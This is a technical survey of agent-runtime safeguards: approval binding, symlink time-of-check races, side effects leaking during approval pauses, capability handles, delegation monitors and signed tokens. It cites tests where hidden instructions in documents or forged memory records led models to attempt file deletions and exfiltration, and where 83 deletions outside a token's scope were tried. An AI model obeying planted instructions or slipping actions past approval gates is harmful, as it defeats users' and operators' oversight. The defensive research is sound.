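A digest fixes the text of a path, but the file that path leads to can still change. Suppose the executor confirms that `reports/failures.md` lies inside the project, and a person approves the write. If `reports` is then replaced with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another folder, the digest still matches, but the executor writes to a file nobody approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lazer and colleagues found that all four frameworks, as configured for their test,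 relied on a path check that no longer held when the frameworks read the file.

Checking the path again just before the write shortens the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the executor has to look the path up once and keep the result:

1. At start-up, it opens the project folder and keeps the handle, which the operating system ties to the folder itself and not to its name.
2. It resolves each requested path from that handle and tells the operating system to refuse any path that leads outside the folder. On Linux, the `openat2` call has an option for this, `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.
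3. It checks the opened file through its handle, then reads or writes through the same handle. Renaming the file or replacing a link no longer redirects the action.

For a new file, the executor can keep a handle to the parent folder open while the person decides. It then creates the file through that handle, with a flag that makes creation fail if the name already exists. Node's standard file library has no equivalent of `openat2`, so the TypeScript executor would need a small native module or a helper program.

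An open handle fixes which file the executor uses, but another process can still edit the contents. If a person approves a self-contained script, the executor can copy it to a folder the agent can't write to, compute the digest from the copy and run the copy. Installed programs should be kept in protected folders for the same reason.

Some conditions, such as whether a quiz is still unpublished, don't involve a file that the executor can hold open. If the service supports it, the executor can send the condition with the change, so that the service checks it and applies the change in one operation.

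### What an approved command starts

The request for `npm test` describes one process, but npm then starts a shell, the shell starts a test runner, and the runner loads test files that may open browsers, call servers or delete folders. Designers have tried three ways to handle this.

Typed operations replace shell text with a short list of choices. For example, the model could select `run_tests` and a suite name, and trusted code would build the argument list. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses trusted code to build commands, and its approvals also cover the network, file and process limits, so an approval for a confined run can't authorize an unconfined one.

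OpenClaw applies a similar idea to "safe bins", programs such as `head` and `wc` that may process piped text without an approval prompt. It rejects file names as arguments to these programs. It never accepts `awk`, `sed` or `jq` as safe bins, because it can't confirm that they will only process their input. Checking the program and its arguments works when the arguments determine what the program does, but a test runner's behaviour depends on the test files.

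**Approval of effects** covers the change itself. In Santos-Grueiro's system, trusted code works out what a patch would do to a repository, and the authorization covers the starting commit, the paths, and their old and new contents. Applying the same patch to a different commit requires a new authorization.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system in 400 coding episodes and observed no unauthorized effects. The agent safely completed the task in 231 episodes. In another 73, the system couldn't parse the output; in 61, it found no authorization for the effect; and in 35, it ran an authorized action that didn't complete the task. The security result depends on the trusted code judging effects correctly and on no side effect bypassing that code.

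Approving effects suits patches because the runtime can calculate the result in advance. For a test run, the runtime would have to run the tests on a disposable copy and show the person what changed, and it still couldn't recall a message that a test had sent over the network.

The third option is **approvals that lapse** when a referenced file changes. The `files` field already does this for `package.json`, and the executor could extend it to every test and installed package. But a coding agent edits files and reruns the tests many times an hour, and each edit would trigger another prompt. This method suits a rarely changed deployment script better than a test suite. For `run_tests`, the best compromise is probably to bind the approval to the exact command and `package.json`, and rely on operating-system limits for everything the command starts.

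### Standing approvals and repeated prompts

The more exact an approval is, the more often the runtime has to request one. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), research on browser warnings and security dialogues shows that people can pay less attention to them after repeated exposure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the same problem in coding agents "approval fatigue".

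Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

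Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers' own code wasn't at risk in the test environment, so developers may do better on real projects. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Still, the decline over a session fits the earlier research on warnings.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. They may dislike many of the plans, but the difference suggests that people look harder at a decision about a whole piece of work than at a single permission prompt.

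*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than other developers, so telling people about the dangers may not help much. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

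Many users avoid the prompts by approving commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow an interpreter, such as Python, to run with any arguments. Since the model can write any program in Python, Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every command, and its automatic mode ignores them. OpenClaw has the same weakness if an allowlist entry names a program without restricting its arguments. It lets users restrict the arguments with a pattern, and it has a stricter setting that still requires approval for code passed directly to an interpreter.

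A team can also reduce prompts by asking only about actions with serious consequences. In the scheme described in the UT Austin slides, an agent can read files and edit a local working copy without asking, and it only has to give notice of shared changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft pull request. Emails, grades and deployments need exact approval, while deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure with extra logging.

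In the example agent, `run_tests` could have a standing rule that covers only the exact request above, applies to one project, and includes the sandbox settings and an expiry date. Each time the rule matches, the executor should still issue a new single-use approval, so that every run in the log is tied to one request. A call with a different argument or folder wouldn't match and would go to a person.

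## Holding side effects while a decision is pending

Tying an approval to one exact request settles what may run once the person agrees. It doesn't settle what else the agent does while the person is deciding. A model can put several tool calls in one message, and many runtimes run them side by side. Suppose the model asks for `run_tests` and `write_report` together, and the runtime starts both:

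```ts
await Promise.all(calls.map((call) => execute(call, session)));
```

Suppose an agent calls `run_tests` and `write_report`. `run_tests` needs a person's approval, but a rule allows any write under `reports/`, so `write_report` runs immediately. The person reads the test command, decides that the whole plan is wrong and refuses. By then the report is on the disk. That does little harm here, but if the second call had emailed the report to customers, the refusal would have come too late. The gate applied its rules correctly to both calls, but the person expected "waiting for approval" to hold the second call too.

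### What a pause promises

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a single-author preprint, turns that expectation into four clauses:

- Approval: while a decision is pending, no side effect that needs approval takes place, on any branch of the work.
- Rejection: a side effect that the person has rejected never takes place.
- Resumption: when a paused run continues, it doesn't repeat side effects that have already happened.
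- Cancellation: once the caller sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, no further side effect from it lands.

LangGraph lets developers lay out an agent's work as a graph of functions. It starts every function that is ready and waits for all of them before beginning the next step. If one function calls `interrupt`, the others in that step keep running. An ordinary error in one function makes LangGraph cancel those still running, but the source code explicitly exempts interrupts, according to an answer in *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a thread on LangChain's forum. LangChain's description of `interrupt` as a function that "pauses graph execution" encourages developers to expect the whole graph to stop.

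In another forum thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a user wants the rest of the graph to keep working while one part waits, and someone replies that `interrupt` pauses the whole run. The two answers are compatible because functions that have already started will finish, but no new step begins.

### What Khan measured

Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js 1.4.7, CrewAI 1.15.1, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. He replaced the model with scripted programs, so any failure had to come from the framework.

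| Framework | Parallel effect ran during the pause | Effect repeated on resuming | Effect landed after cancellation | Effect landed after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes, from a thread | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, from a thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, from a thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, from a thread | no |
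| CrewAI | has no gate before the action | not tested | yes | yes, before the caller learns of the timeout |

All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action (four designs, since LangGraph.js is a port) let a parallel side effect happen during the pause. The other columns vary more, which suggests that those failures are avoidable. LangGraph restarts an interrupted function from its first line, so anything the function did before requesting approval happens twice. The three frameworks with a "no" in that column keep finished work. Cancellation depends on how the tool runs. Python can cancel an asynchronous function while it waits, but not a tool that is busy on a separate thread. OpenAI's SDK partly addresses this by not allowing a timeout on a tool that it couldn't stop.

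To find out which side effects run while an approval is pending, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight functions, each with one approval step and one to three side effects. All 577 effects in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. In a separate test, the length of the pause made no difference. The parallel effect finishes before LangGraph returns control to the program that shows the prompt, so even an immediate answer comes too late to prevent it.

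Khan gave four live models three tasks, 100 times each, and checked whether the model asked for a risky action and a harmless lookup in the same turn. When it did, the risky action always ran during the approval pause. The models made both requests together in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model.

But the test graph put the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on the other. If both had been on the same branch, LangGraph would have held the action, as it held those 363 effects. The 215 runs therefore show how often models produce parallel calls on these tasks, in a graph that already let the action run without waiting for approval. They don't show an action bypassing an approval step on its own branch. A developer could easily build a similar graph by putting "approve the release" and "notify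 customers" on separate branches and assuming that the second will wait for the first.

The three tasks were also the ones most likely to cause the problem. On the full set of ten that Khan wrote, GPT-4o produced the risky combination in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations by other researchers, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made their changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that contained a write also contained a lookup. GPT-4o made two or more writes in nine of its 52 turns that contained a write, while Claude never made more than one.

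Whether a model requests actions together seems to depend more on the task than on any caution in the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each had two independent parts, such as deploying a program and notifying a channel, the model requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be more or less likely to do this. If a runtime is safe only because the model requests one action at a time, the next model update can make it unsafe.

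Khan repeated the framework tests in several environments, but independent confirmation is incomplete. The forum answer about LangGraph's source code supports the explanation of why parallel functions continue. LangGraph's maintainers have merged a fix for a single interrupt, but their issue about the missing barrier when several approvals are pending at once is still open. Khan also found 13 public bug reports of failures in this family. None describes a parallel action that ran while someone was deciding, so the evidence for that failure is Khan's tests. Several other developers reproduced a related LangGraph bug that Khan reported, in which a crash at the wrong moment repeats a completed side effect.

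### Wait, leak or ask

Khan argues that a runtime with parallel branches has only three options when one branch is waiting for approval. It can make the other branches' side effects wait too, let them happen during the pause, or send every effect through an admission point, a component that decides whether to admit each effect at the moment it is attempted and doesn't depend on the order in which the framework schedules its work.

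The argument depends on branches running at the same time and completing their side effects independently, which a runtime doesn't have to allow. The agent that comes with τ-bench keeps only the first tool call of each turn, which is crude but works. The example executor could be less restrictive, because `plan` only describes an action. It could collect a verdict on every call in the turn before performing any writes or process starts, while letting reads go ahead. An approved report would then wait for the decision about the tests. Khan rightly counts this as a loss of parallelism, but a file write takes milliseconds and a model call takes seconds, so the loss matters mainly when people take an hour to answer.

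Khan also assumes that an approval suspends only its own branch, and that the answer can't arrive until the framework has left the current step. LangGraph works that way. In the example executor, `askPerson` waits inside `execute` instead, but a parallel write can still finish during that wait unless something holds it back, so Khan's conclusion still applies. Raising an error in LangGraph comes close to stopping the other branches as well, but it can't undo an effect that has already happened, and a tool on a separate thread keeps running.

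With the assumptions loosened like this, the argument is nearly true by definition. Either something delays the other effect or nothing does, and whatever delays it is either part of the scheduler or separate from it. The argument is therefore useful for sorting designs but gives little reason to prefer one. As Khan acknowledges, it also doesn't show that the admission point must be a separate program, since a framework could build one in. Khan argues for keeping it outside on practical grounds, because a team that uses several frameworks can install one gate now instead of waiting for each maintainer to fix the scheduler.

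### SoundGate on the example agent

SoundGate, Khan's admission point, is a small Rust program that runs beside the agent. Before a side effect, a wrapper around the tool submits a request, and it performs the effect only if the answer is "release". In the example agent, the executor would submit the request just before `perform`. The core of the algorithm looks like this in TypeScript:

```ts
type Effect = { run: string; key: string; needsApproval: boolean };
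const idOf = (run: string, key: string) => JSON.stringify([run, key]);

const cancelled = new Set<string>();       // runs
const released = new Set<string>();        // effects
const rejected = new Set<string>();        // effects
const pending = new Map<string, Effect>(); // effects awaiting an answer

function submit(e: Effect) {
  const id = idOf(e.run, e.key);
  if (cancelled.has(e.run)) return "refused: cancelled";
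  if (released.has(id)) return "refused: duplicate";
  if (rejected.has(id)) return "refused: rejected";
  if (pending.has(id)) return "held";
  if (e.needsApproval) {
    pending.set(id, e);
    return "held";
  }
  released.add(id);
  return "release";
}

function decideHeld(run: string, key: string, approved: boolean) {
  const id = idOf(run, key);
  if (cancelled.has(run)) return "refused: cancelled";
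  if (!pending.delete(id)) return "refused: nothing pending";
  (approved ? released : rejected).add(id);
  return approved ? "release" : "refused: rejected";
}

function cancel(run: string) {
  cancelled.add(run);
  for (const [id, e] of pending) if (e.run === run) pending.delete(id);
}
```

Suppose the model again issues the test and report calls together, and this time both need approval. The executor submits both calls to the gate, which holds them. The person approves the tests and rejects the report, so the tests start and the report is never written to disk. If the runtime mistakenly resubmits the report under the same key, the gate refuses it again.

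If the report arrives with `needsApproval: false`, the gate releases it immediately, even though the tests are still on hold. By design, a hold in SoundGate suspends only one effect, not the rest of the run. SoundGate therefore stops the leak only because the parallel effect also requires approval. The executor from the start of this section already holds effects individually, and the report was still written before the refusal. A team that wants one pending decision to stop all writes from the same run has to add that rule and submit the whole turn before performing any of it. Otherwise, a report submitted just before the tests would still get through.

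**Duplicates after a restart.** Suppose the gate releases the tests and the runtime crashes while they are running. On restart, the runtime resumes the turn and submits the same run and key, and the gate refuses the request as a duplicate. SoundGate can still detect duplicates after it crashes if the operator turns on its log, which it writes to disk before answering. After a crash, it reads the log before accepting requests. It doesn't save held requests, so the runtime has to resubmit them, and the gate holds them again.

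The gate recognises a repeated effect by its key, so if the runtime generates a new key for each attempt, the tests run twice. Khan suggests either naming the effect in code, as in `refund:` followed by the order number, or hashing the arguments. For a coding agent, a hash alone is too broad, because the agent may edit a file and legitimately run `npm test` again in the same run, and the gate would reject the second test run as a duplicate. Adding the tool call's identifier to the key solves this, provided the runtime saved the model's message before acting on it and reuses the identifier after a crash.

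A name like `refund:` plus an order number has the opposite weakness, since it omits the amount. SoundGate compares only the keys, not the contents of the effect, so the executor still needs the digest of the exact request.

A duplicate refusal also doesn't show whether the effect happened. The gate records the release first, so a crash immediately afterwards can leave a recorded release whose effect never ran. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain why no ordering of these steps solves the problem when the effect happens in an outside service. If the program records its intent first, it may end up with a record of a pull request that doesn't exist, and if it creates the pull request first, it may create another one after a crash. The slides recommend putting a stable marker in the pull request, searching for it on restart, and creating the pull request only if the marker is absent. For `reports/failures.md`,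 the executor can check the file. An interrupted test run leaves no such marker, so someone has to decide whether to run it again.

LangChain's *durable execution* recommends wrapping side effects in tasks, so that LangGraph can reuse their saved results when the workflow resumes. A task that crashed before saving its result still needs the check.

**Late effects after cancellation.** If the user cancels the run while `write_report` is still preparing its text on a separate thread, the thread keeps running and eventually submits the write. The gate checks for cancellation first and rejects the write. Cancelling also discards the run's held requests, so clicking "approve" afterwards does nothing.

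The gate can't recall an effect it has already released, so a write still happens if the cancellation arrives a moment after the release. It can't recall `npm test` either, and that single release covers a process that may run for minutes. To cancel it, the executor has to stop the process and anything the process has started.

### Verification and cost

With SoundGate in place, the risky action did not get through in any of the 1,200 live runs. This result follows almost directly from the algorithm, if the algorithm is correct and the tools submit their effects. Khan focused most of the checking on the algorithm.

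The proofs concern a simplified model of the core. Khan used Verus, a proof tool for Rust, to show that the model meets its guarantees when requests arrive one at a time. A second tool, TLC, checked every possible order of overlapping requests in small cases, up to about 75 million distinct states, and found no violation. A further proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

Khan tested whether the real program matched the model by sending both the same 12 million random operations and comparing the results after each one. The results never differed. For two runs with two keys each, the comparison covered every reachable state and every operation. Another tool, Loom, checked the Rust code with two threads competing for it. To check the tests, Khan introduced five faults, and the tests caught all five.

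The work also uncovered bugs. In an early version, a runtime could get a held request released by resubmitting it with approval switched off, and a later approval would release it again. The line in `submit` that returns "held" for any pending request fixes this. TLC found another bug, in which a late rejection left an already released effect marked as both released and rejected.

The proofs are unusually thorough for a program of this size, but they cover little beyond the gate's answers. They assume that the Rust standard library, the network connection and the disk work correctly, and they don't apply to an optional version that runs on several machines. They also can't show that a tool submits its effects at all, so Khan relies on a linter and operating system limits for that.

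The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench retail conversations with automatic approval, each lasting 30 to 40 seconds, it added a median of 1.1 ms to each write and released all 20 legitimate writes. The sample is small, and automatic approval leaves out the wait for a person, which will be much longer than the gate's own delay. In a separate test on Khan's workstation, writing the log to disk before each answer raised the median to between 7 and 11 ms. The wrapper takes 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. Most of the work is finding every tool that needs it, which is already done in the example agent because the executor performs all the actions.

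### Temporal compared

An established workflow engine such as Temporal might make all this unnecessary. Temporal records the result of each completed activity, its term for a unit of work such as a payment or a file write. After a crash, it replays the workflow and uses the recorded results instead of repeating the work. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, with automatic retries limited to a single attempt.

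Temporal did not duplicate an effect completed before the approval wait, even after Khan shut down the worker and forced a full replay. Its other results were much like the agent frameworks'. A parallel activity carried out its side effect while the workflow was waiting for a decision, and an activity that outlived its deadline still finished. After a cancellation, a blocking activity still completed its effect unless it sent heartbeats, the regular signals Temporal uses to tell an activity to stop.

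These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't claim that waiting in one branch pauses the others. Khan advises teams starting from scratch to adopt such an engine because replay "solves this by construction". Given these results, that claim is too generous, because replay solves the duplicates but the team still has to hold parallel effects and refuse late ones. Khan's wrapper did both when placed around Temporal's activities.

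## Capability handles that exist only during an approved call

So far, the executor performs every action itself, working from a typed request that the tool returns. This requires the tool to describe its action in advance, which third-party code often can't do. Suppose the team wants `write_report` to use a formatting library that takes an output object and calls its `write` method when the document is ready. The executor can pass the library a capability handle, an object that can write only one file and fails if used after this call. The team then doesn't have to rewrite the library to return requests.

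The person or rule then approves a path and a size limit, since the final text doesn't exist yet. If someone needs to read the text first, the library can write to memory, and the tool can return an ordinary write request.

### Holding the reference is the permission

Dennis and Van Horn defined capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which dealt with computers that ran several people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as only read it or both read and write it. To use an object, a program gave the number of its entry in the list. The program could change the list only through operations of the supervisor, the core of the system.

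*Early Capability Architectures* describes two of those operations. GRANT copied a capability to a subordinate computation's list, with access rights the parent specified, and UNGRANT deleted it. A user could test a new procedure in a subordinate computation so that an error wouldn't destroy the user's other objects.

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the same idea for objects inside a program. An object can affect the world outside itself only by sending messages to objects it has references to. It can get a reference in four ways: it has one from the start, it creates the other object, its creator supplies one, or an object that already has references to both passes one along. A reviewer can therefore put an upper bound on what a piece of code might do by tracing references, without predicting how the code will behave.

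### A handle for one report

In the example agent, the executor creates the handle and passes it to the tool:

```ts
type WriteHandle = { write(text: string): Promise<void> };
type HandleTool = { run(args: any, out: WriteHandle): Promise<string> };
type Limits = { path: string; maxBytes: number; ms: number };

function openContext({ path, maxBytes, ms }: Limits) {
  const deadline = performance.now() + ms;
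  let open = true;
  let started: Promise<unknown> | undefined;

  const handle: WriteHandle = Object.freeze({
    async write(text: string) {
      if (!(open && performance.now() < deadline)) throw new Error("Handle closed");
      if (started) throw new Error("Handle already used");
      if (!(Buffer.byteLength(text) <= maxBytes)) throw new Error("Text too long");
      started = perform({ kind: "write", path, text });
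      await started;
    },
  });

  async function close() {
    open = false;
    await started?.catch(() => {}); // let a write in progress finish
  }
  return { handle, close };
}

async function callWithHandle(tool: HandleTool, args: any, limits: Limits) {
  const context = openContext(limits);
  try {
    return await tool.run(args, context.handle);
  } finally {
    await context.close();
  }
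}

const writeReport: HandleTool = {
  async run({ text }, out) {
    await formatter.save(text, out); // the library calls out.write(...)
    return "Report saved";
  },
};
```

The model calls `write_report` with the path `reports/failures.md` and some text. As before, the executor parses the call, applies its rules, gets approval if the call needs it and logs the decision. `callWithHandle` then opens the approved context, the period in which the handle works. `out.write` has no path parameter, so neither the tool nor the library can use it to write the text anywhere else. When the library calls `out.write`, the executor's own code runs the checks and changes the file.

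The context closes when `run` returns or throws an error. `close` also waits for any write that the tool started but didn't wait for, so the log can't show the call as finished while the file is still changing.

For `run_tests`, the handle would have one method, `start()`, which would take no arguments because the executor fixed the program, its arguments, folder and environment at approval. The handle's `close` would also have to stop the running process, as a cancellation does.

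Suppose `write_report` stores `out` in a global variable so that a timer can refresh the report every hour. The variable still refers to the same object after the call, but `open` is false, so the first refresh fails with "Handle closed". The refresh needs a new tool call and a new approval decision.

The refresh fails even while another `write_report` call is running, because each context has its own `open` variable. A single "approved" flag for the whole runtime would be a mistake because Node switches between unfinished calls, so the timer could fire during another approved call and write under that approval.

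### The properties of a handle

The model never receives this handle, and tool code can't forge it because `path` and `open` are local variables of `openContext`, and JavaScript doesn't let outside code read or set them. A tool can build its own object with a `write` method, but that object isn't connected to the executor. `Object.freeze` stops one holder from replacing `write` before another holder uses it.

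The handle allows only one operation on one path, up to a size limit. Because a symbolic link can redirect a path, `perform` should write through the project folder that the executor already holds open.

The handle **expires** so that a tool that hangs can't keep using it indefinitely, since `close` runs only when the tool finishes. The code measures time with `performance.now()`, which doesn't jump when someone corrects the computer's clock.

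The handle is single-use, and a failed attempt uses it up, as with the approvals in `runApproved`. Similarly, the monitor in *Agenra* deducts a call from the task's quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it after a failure.

*Agenra* also describes a problem with permissions that calls use up. Suppose a task may delete objects A and B once each, and the monitor searches an ordered list with one permission for B, then one for A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and deleting B then fails. The task can also delete A twice. With handles, the caller chooses which permission to use, so deleting A and then B can still work, but the widened handle still lets the task delete A twice.

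Finally, the executor can **revoke** the handle. The tool holds a reference to a forwarder, which passes messages to the real target only while a switch is on. Whoever created the forwarder keeps the switch. After revocation, the tool still has its reference, but the forwarder no longer passes messages on. Miller calls this arrangement a caretaker and credits it to Redell (1974). Miller and colleagues list the belief that capabilities can't be revoked among the myths about capability systems.

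A caretaker works only if the tool never gets a direct reference to the target. If `write` returned the open file, for example, the tool could keep the file and use it after the handle closed, so `write` should return nothing or plain data. Where a method has to return another object, Miller wraps that object in a caretaker too, and a single switch disables them all. He calls this a membrane. A membrane can't take back text that a tool has already read, so closing a read handle prevents only further reads.

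Forwarding also complicates audits. Miller points out that a list of everyone with direct access to an object leaves out anyone who reaches it through a forwarder. In the example agent, such a list for `reports/failures.md` would contain only the executor, so the log has to record which call received each handle.

### Passing a smaller permission to a sub-agent

An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that enforces this. In its example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and gives the formatting to a worker agent. The contract contains a hidden instruction for the worker to send the restrictive clauses to an outside address. The monitor blocks the message because the worker may send text only to the user.

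Each permission in DelegateGuard names its holder, a purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and the permitted destinations. It also limits how many further times agents can pass it on. The monitor has four operations: `mintRoot` creates the first permission from the user's task, `delegate` creates a smaller one, `revoke` cancels one with all its descendants, and `authorize` checks an action. Cut down to operations and paths, they look like this:

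```ts
type Grant = { holder: string; ops: string[]; paths: string[]; depth: number };
const table = new Map<string, Grant & { parent?: string; revoked: boolean }>();
const within = (a: string[], b: string[]) => a.every((x) => b.includes(x));

function mintRoot(grant: Grant, parent?: string) { // trusted code only
  const id = randomUUID();
  table.set(id, { ...structuredClone(grant), parent, revoked: false });
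  return id;
}

function active(id: string): boolean {
  const g = table.get(id);
  return !!g && !g.revoked && (g.parent === undefined || active(g.parent));
}

function delegate(parent: string, child: Grant) {
  const p = table.get(parent);
  const ok = p && active(parent) && child.depth >= 0 && child.depth < p.depth
    && within(child.ops, p.ops) && within(child.paths, p.paths);
  if (!ok) throw new Error("Refused");
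  return mintRoot(child, parent);
}

function revoke(id: string) {
  const g = table.get(id);
  if (g) g.revoked = true;
}

function authorize(id: string, holder: string, op: string, path: string) {
  const g = table.get(id);
  return !!g && active(id) && g.holder === holder
    && g.ops.includes(op) && g.paths.includes(path);
}
```

Suppose the main agent has a permission with a depth of 1 that lets it write two reports and start the tests. It gives a sub-agent a permission with a depth of 0 that covers only writing `reports/failures.md`. If text in the logs misleads the sub-agent into requesting a write to `package.json`, `authorize` returns false. The sub-agent can't create a permission for a helper of its own, because the new depth would have to be less than 0 and depths can't be negative. If the user cancels the task, the executor revokes the main agent's permission, and a sub-agent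 that resumes later fails the `active` check.

The executor, not the agent, must supply `holder`. When `authorize` returns true, the executor opens a context for that call, as before. A handle opened before the cancellation would stay open until its call ended, so `write` should also check `active(id)`. DelegateGuard's implementation has no expiry times, although Tran-Truong and colleagues say deployments can add them.

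In the main test, DelegateGuard refused all 45 prepared violations and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The paper calls this a conformance check, because every violation named a destination or permission outside the grant, and any correct implementation would refuse it. The comparison with a fixed list of allowed destinations is more informative. DelegateGuard refused all ten actions in which a worker either continued after its task was cancelled or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination, while the fixed list allowed them all.

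Tran-Truong and colleagues also wrote 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the permissions granted. Three leaked secrets by posting them in a public code review comment, which was the worker's legitimate destination. The researchers prove that no monitor that ignores content can prevent this, since a harmless comment and one containing a secret may differ only in content. The same limit applies to `out.write`. If a web server publishes the report, the handle cannot keep passwords out of it, so either an automated check or a person has to review the text.

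The result also depends heavily on the first permission, which `mintRoot` creates. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. `delegate` can only narrow that permission, so an operator should confirm every new outside destination.

### Objects and signed tokens

The handle in `openContext` works only inside the executor's process. Astrid, an agent runtime written in Rust, also has permissions that survive a restart, which it represents as signed tokens. When a person chooses "Allow Always", Astrid creates a token containing a resource pattern, the permitted operation and a link to the approval's log entry. It signs the token with the runtime's private key using Ed25519, a public-key signature method. Later calls that match the pattern skip the prompt.

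Such a token is a standing approval and can be much broader than a handle. The usage example in Astrid's documentation uses the pattern `mcp://filesystem:*`, which covers every tool on a file server, and sets no time limit. Astrid also supports exact names, expiry and single use, which would make a token similar to the handle above.

Astrid checks a stored token's signature and expiry on every read, because another program could have altered the file. Tokens that last only for the session stay in trusted memory, so Astrid validates them once, on arrival. Skipping later signature checks for these tokens is reasonable, but a token that was valid on arrival can still expire. According to the documentation, Astrid repeats neither check for session tokens, so a runtime that copies this design should add an expiry check at each use.

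A handle needs a signature when it passes through a place the executor doesn't control, such as a shared disk or a network, and the receiver can't query the executor. If the receiver can query the executor, a long random identifier is enough, and the executor looks it up in a table, as `authorize` does. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a proposal by the code-scanning company Semgrep for permissions between agents, allows both these identifiers and signed formats.

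If several services check tokens with a shared secret key, each of them can also create tokens. Ed25519 avoids this because the services need only the public key to check a token. Neither type of signature shows whether someone has already used or revoked a token, so the services also need a common, up-to-date record. Astrid saves a revocation to disk before it updates memory, so a crash between the two steps can't make the token valid again.

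### A test of runtime token checks

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested token checks on file deletion. The agent's memory contained a forged record with an instruction to delete files. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The runtime refused every call without a valid token, so no unauthorized deletions were executed.

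Leong notes that this figure holds "by construction". The code refuses any call without a token, and these calls had none, so the result would be 0% for any model. The attempts are the useful finding, because they show how little the judgement of three of the four models protected the files. Leong also presented used tokens a second time, and the runtime refused all 452. Each reuse came immediately and within one process, so the test doesn't show what happens when several processes share a store of tokens.

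Another test ran GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on real folders. Of its 1,350 trials, 750 ended before the model received anything, because the software had rejected a forged, altered, reused or unsigned record. No trial removed a file outside the token's scope, although the models attempted 83 such deletions, 34 of them through a symbolic link. A check that only compared the text of the paths would have allowed all 34. This is good evidence for resolving links before comparing paths, because the paths came from models rather than from a programmer's list of test cases.

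The checks didn't stop bad requests that fell within the token's scope. In 42 trials, a trusted component with a valid token passed on an attacker's instructions, and in 31 of them the agent deleted files that the token covered. A misled model can likewise fill an approved report with false text.

Leong's revised paper limits its enforcement claims to the checks that the tests exercised. Leong released no code or data with it and didn't test stolen tokens or changes between check and use.

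### Handles that don't restrict anything

Some libraries provide an object that restricts access but let callers omit it. agnt, a Rust library of agent tools, has a `FilesystemRoot` that confines paths to one folder. Its file tools hold this root in an optional field, which `WriteFile::with_sandbox` sets and `WriteFile::new` leaves empty. When the field is empty, the tool uses whatever path the model supplies. The documentation warns about this, but a developer who calls the usual constructor gets a tool with the process's full access to the disk.

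agnt's shell tool, in the same file, avoids this problem by having no default constructor, "because there is no safe default". The developer has to supply a list of programs and a working folder. If `WriteFile` required a root in the same way, forgetting the restriction would cause a compile error. A team that needs an unrestricted version could name its constructor `new_unrestricted` so that a reviewer would notice it.

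koda, a coding agent also written in Rust, puts a file-system interface in the registry that holds its tools. The runtime can replace the ordinary local file system with a sandboxed one by calling `set_fs`, so nobody has to set a restriction on each tool. But the registry starts with the ordinary one, and someone has to remember the call. koda also checks paths separately, so a forgotten call doesn't remove every restriction. The constructor could still require a file system, which would make the choice explicit.

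In typesec, a Rust library for agent permissions, a protected tool won't run unless the caller supplies a capability. The function that runs the tool acts on a resource stored in the tool and uses the capability only to write a log entry. It doesn't check that the capability is for that resource. The compiler checks that the types match, but one type can cover many resources, so a caller could use a capability for one resource to act on another unless other code prevents it. Comparing the resources' identifiers would fix this. A simpler design is to act through the capability, as `out.write` does, because then there is no second resource to compare.

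### Why handles need a ban on direct access

A handle limits only what code can do through it. The Node process keeps its ambient authority, so the tool, the formatting library and every package they depend on can still import the file library, whether the handle is open, closed or missing.

Miller's limit on what code can do holds only if references are the code's only source of power. An `import` statement is another source, because every module can use it to obtain the file library by name. What `write_report` received from the executor therefore sets no upper limit on what it can do. Miller's design removes this other source in the loader, the component that turns code into running objects. His loader gives new code only the references that the caller lists, while Node's normally supplies any built-in library a module names.

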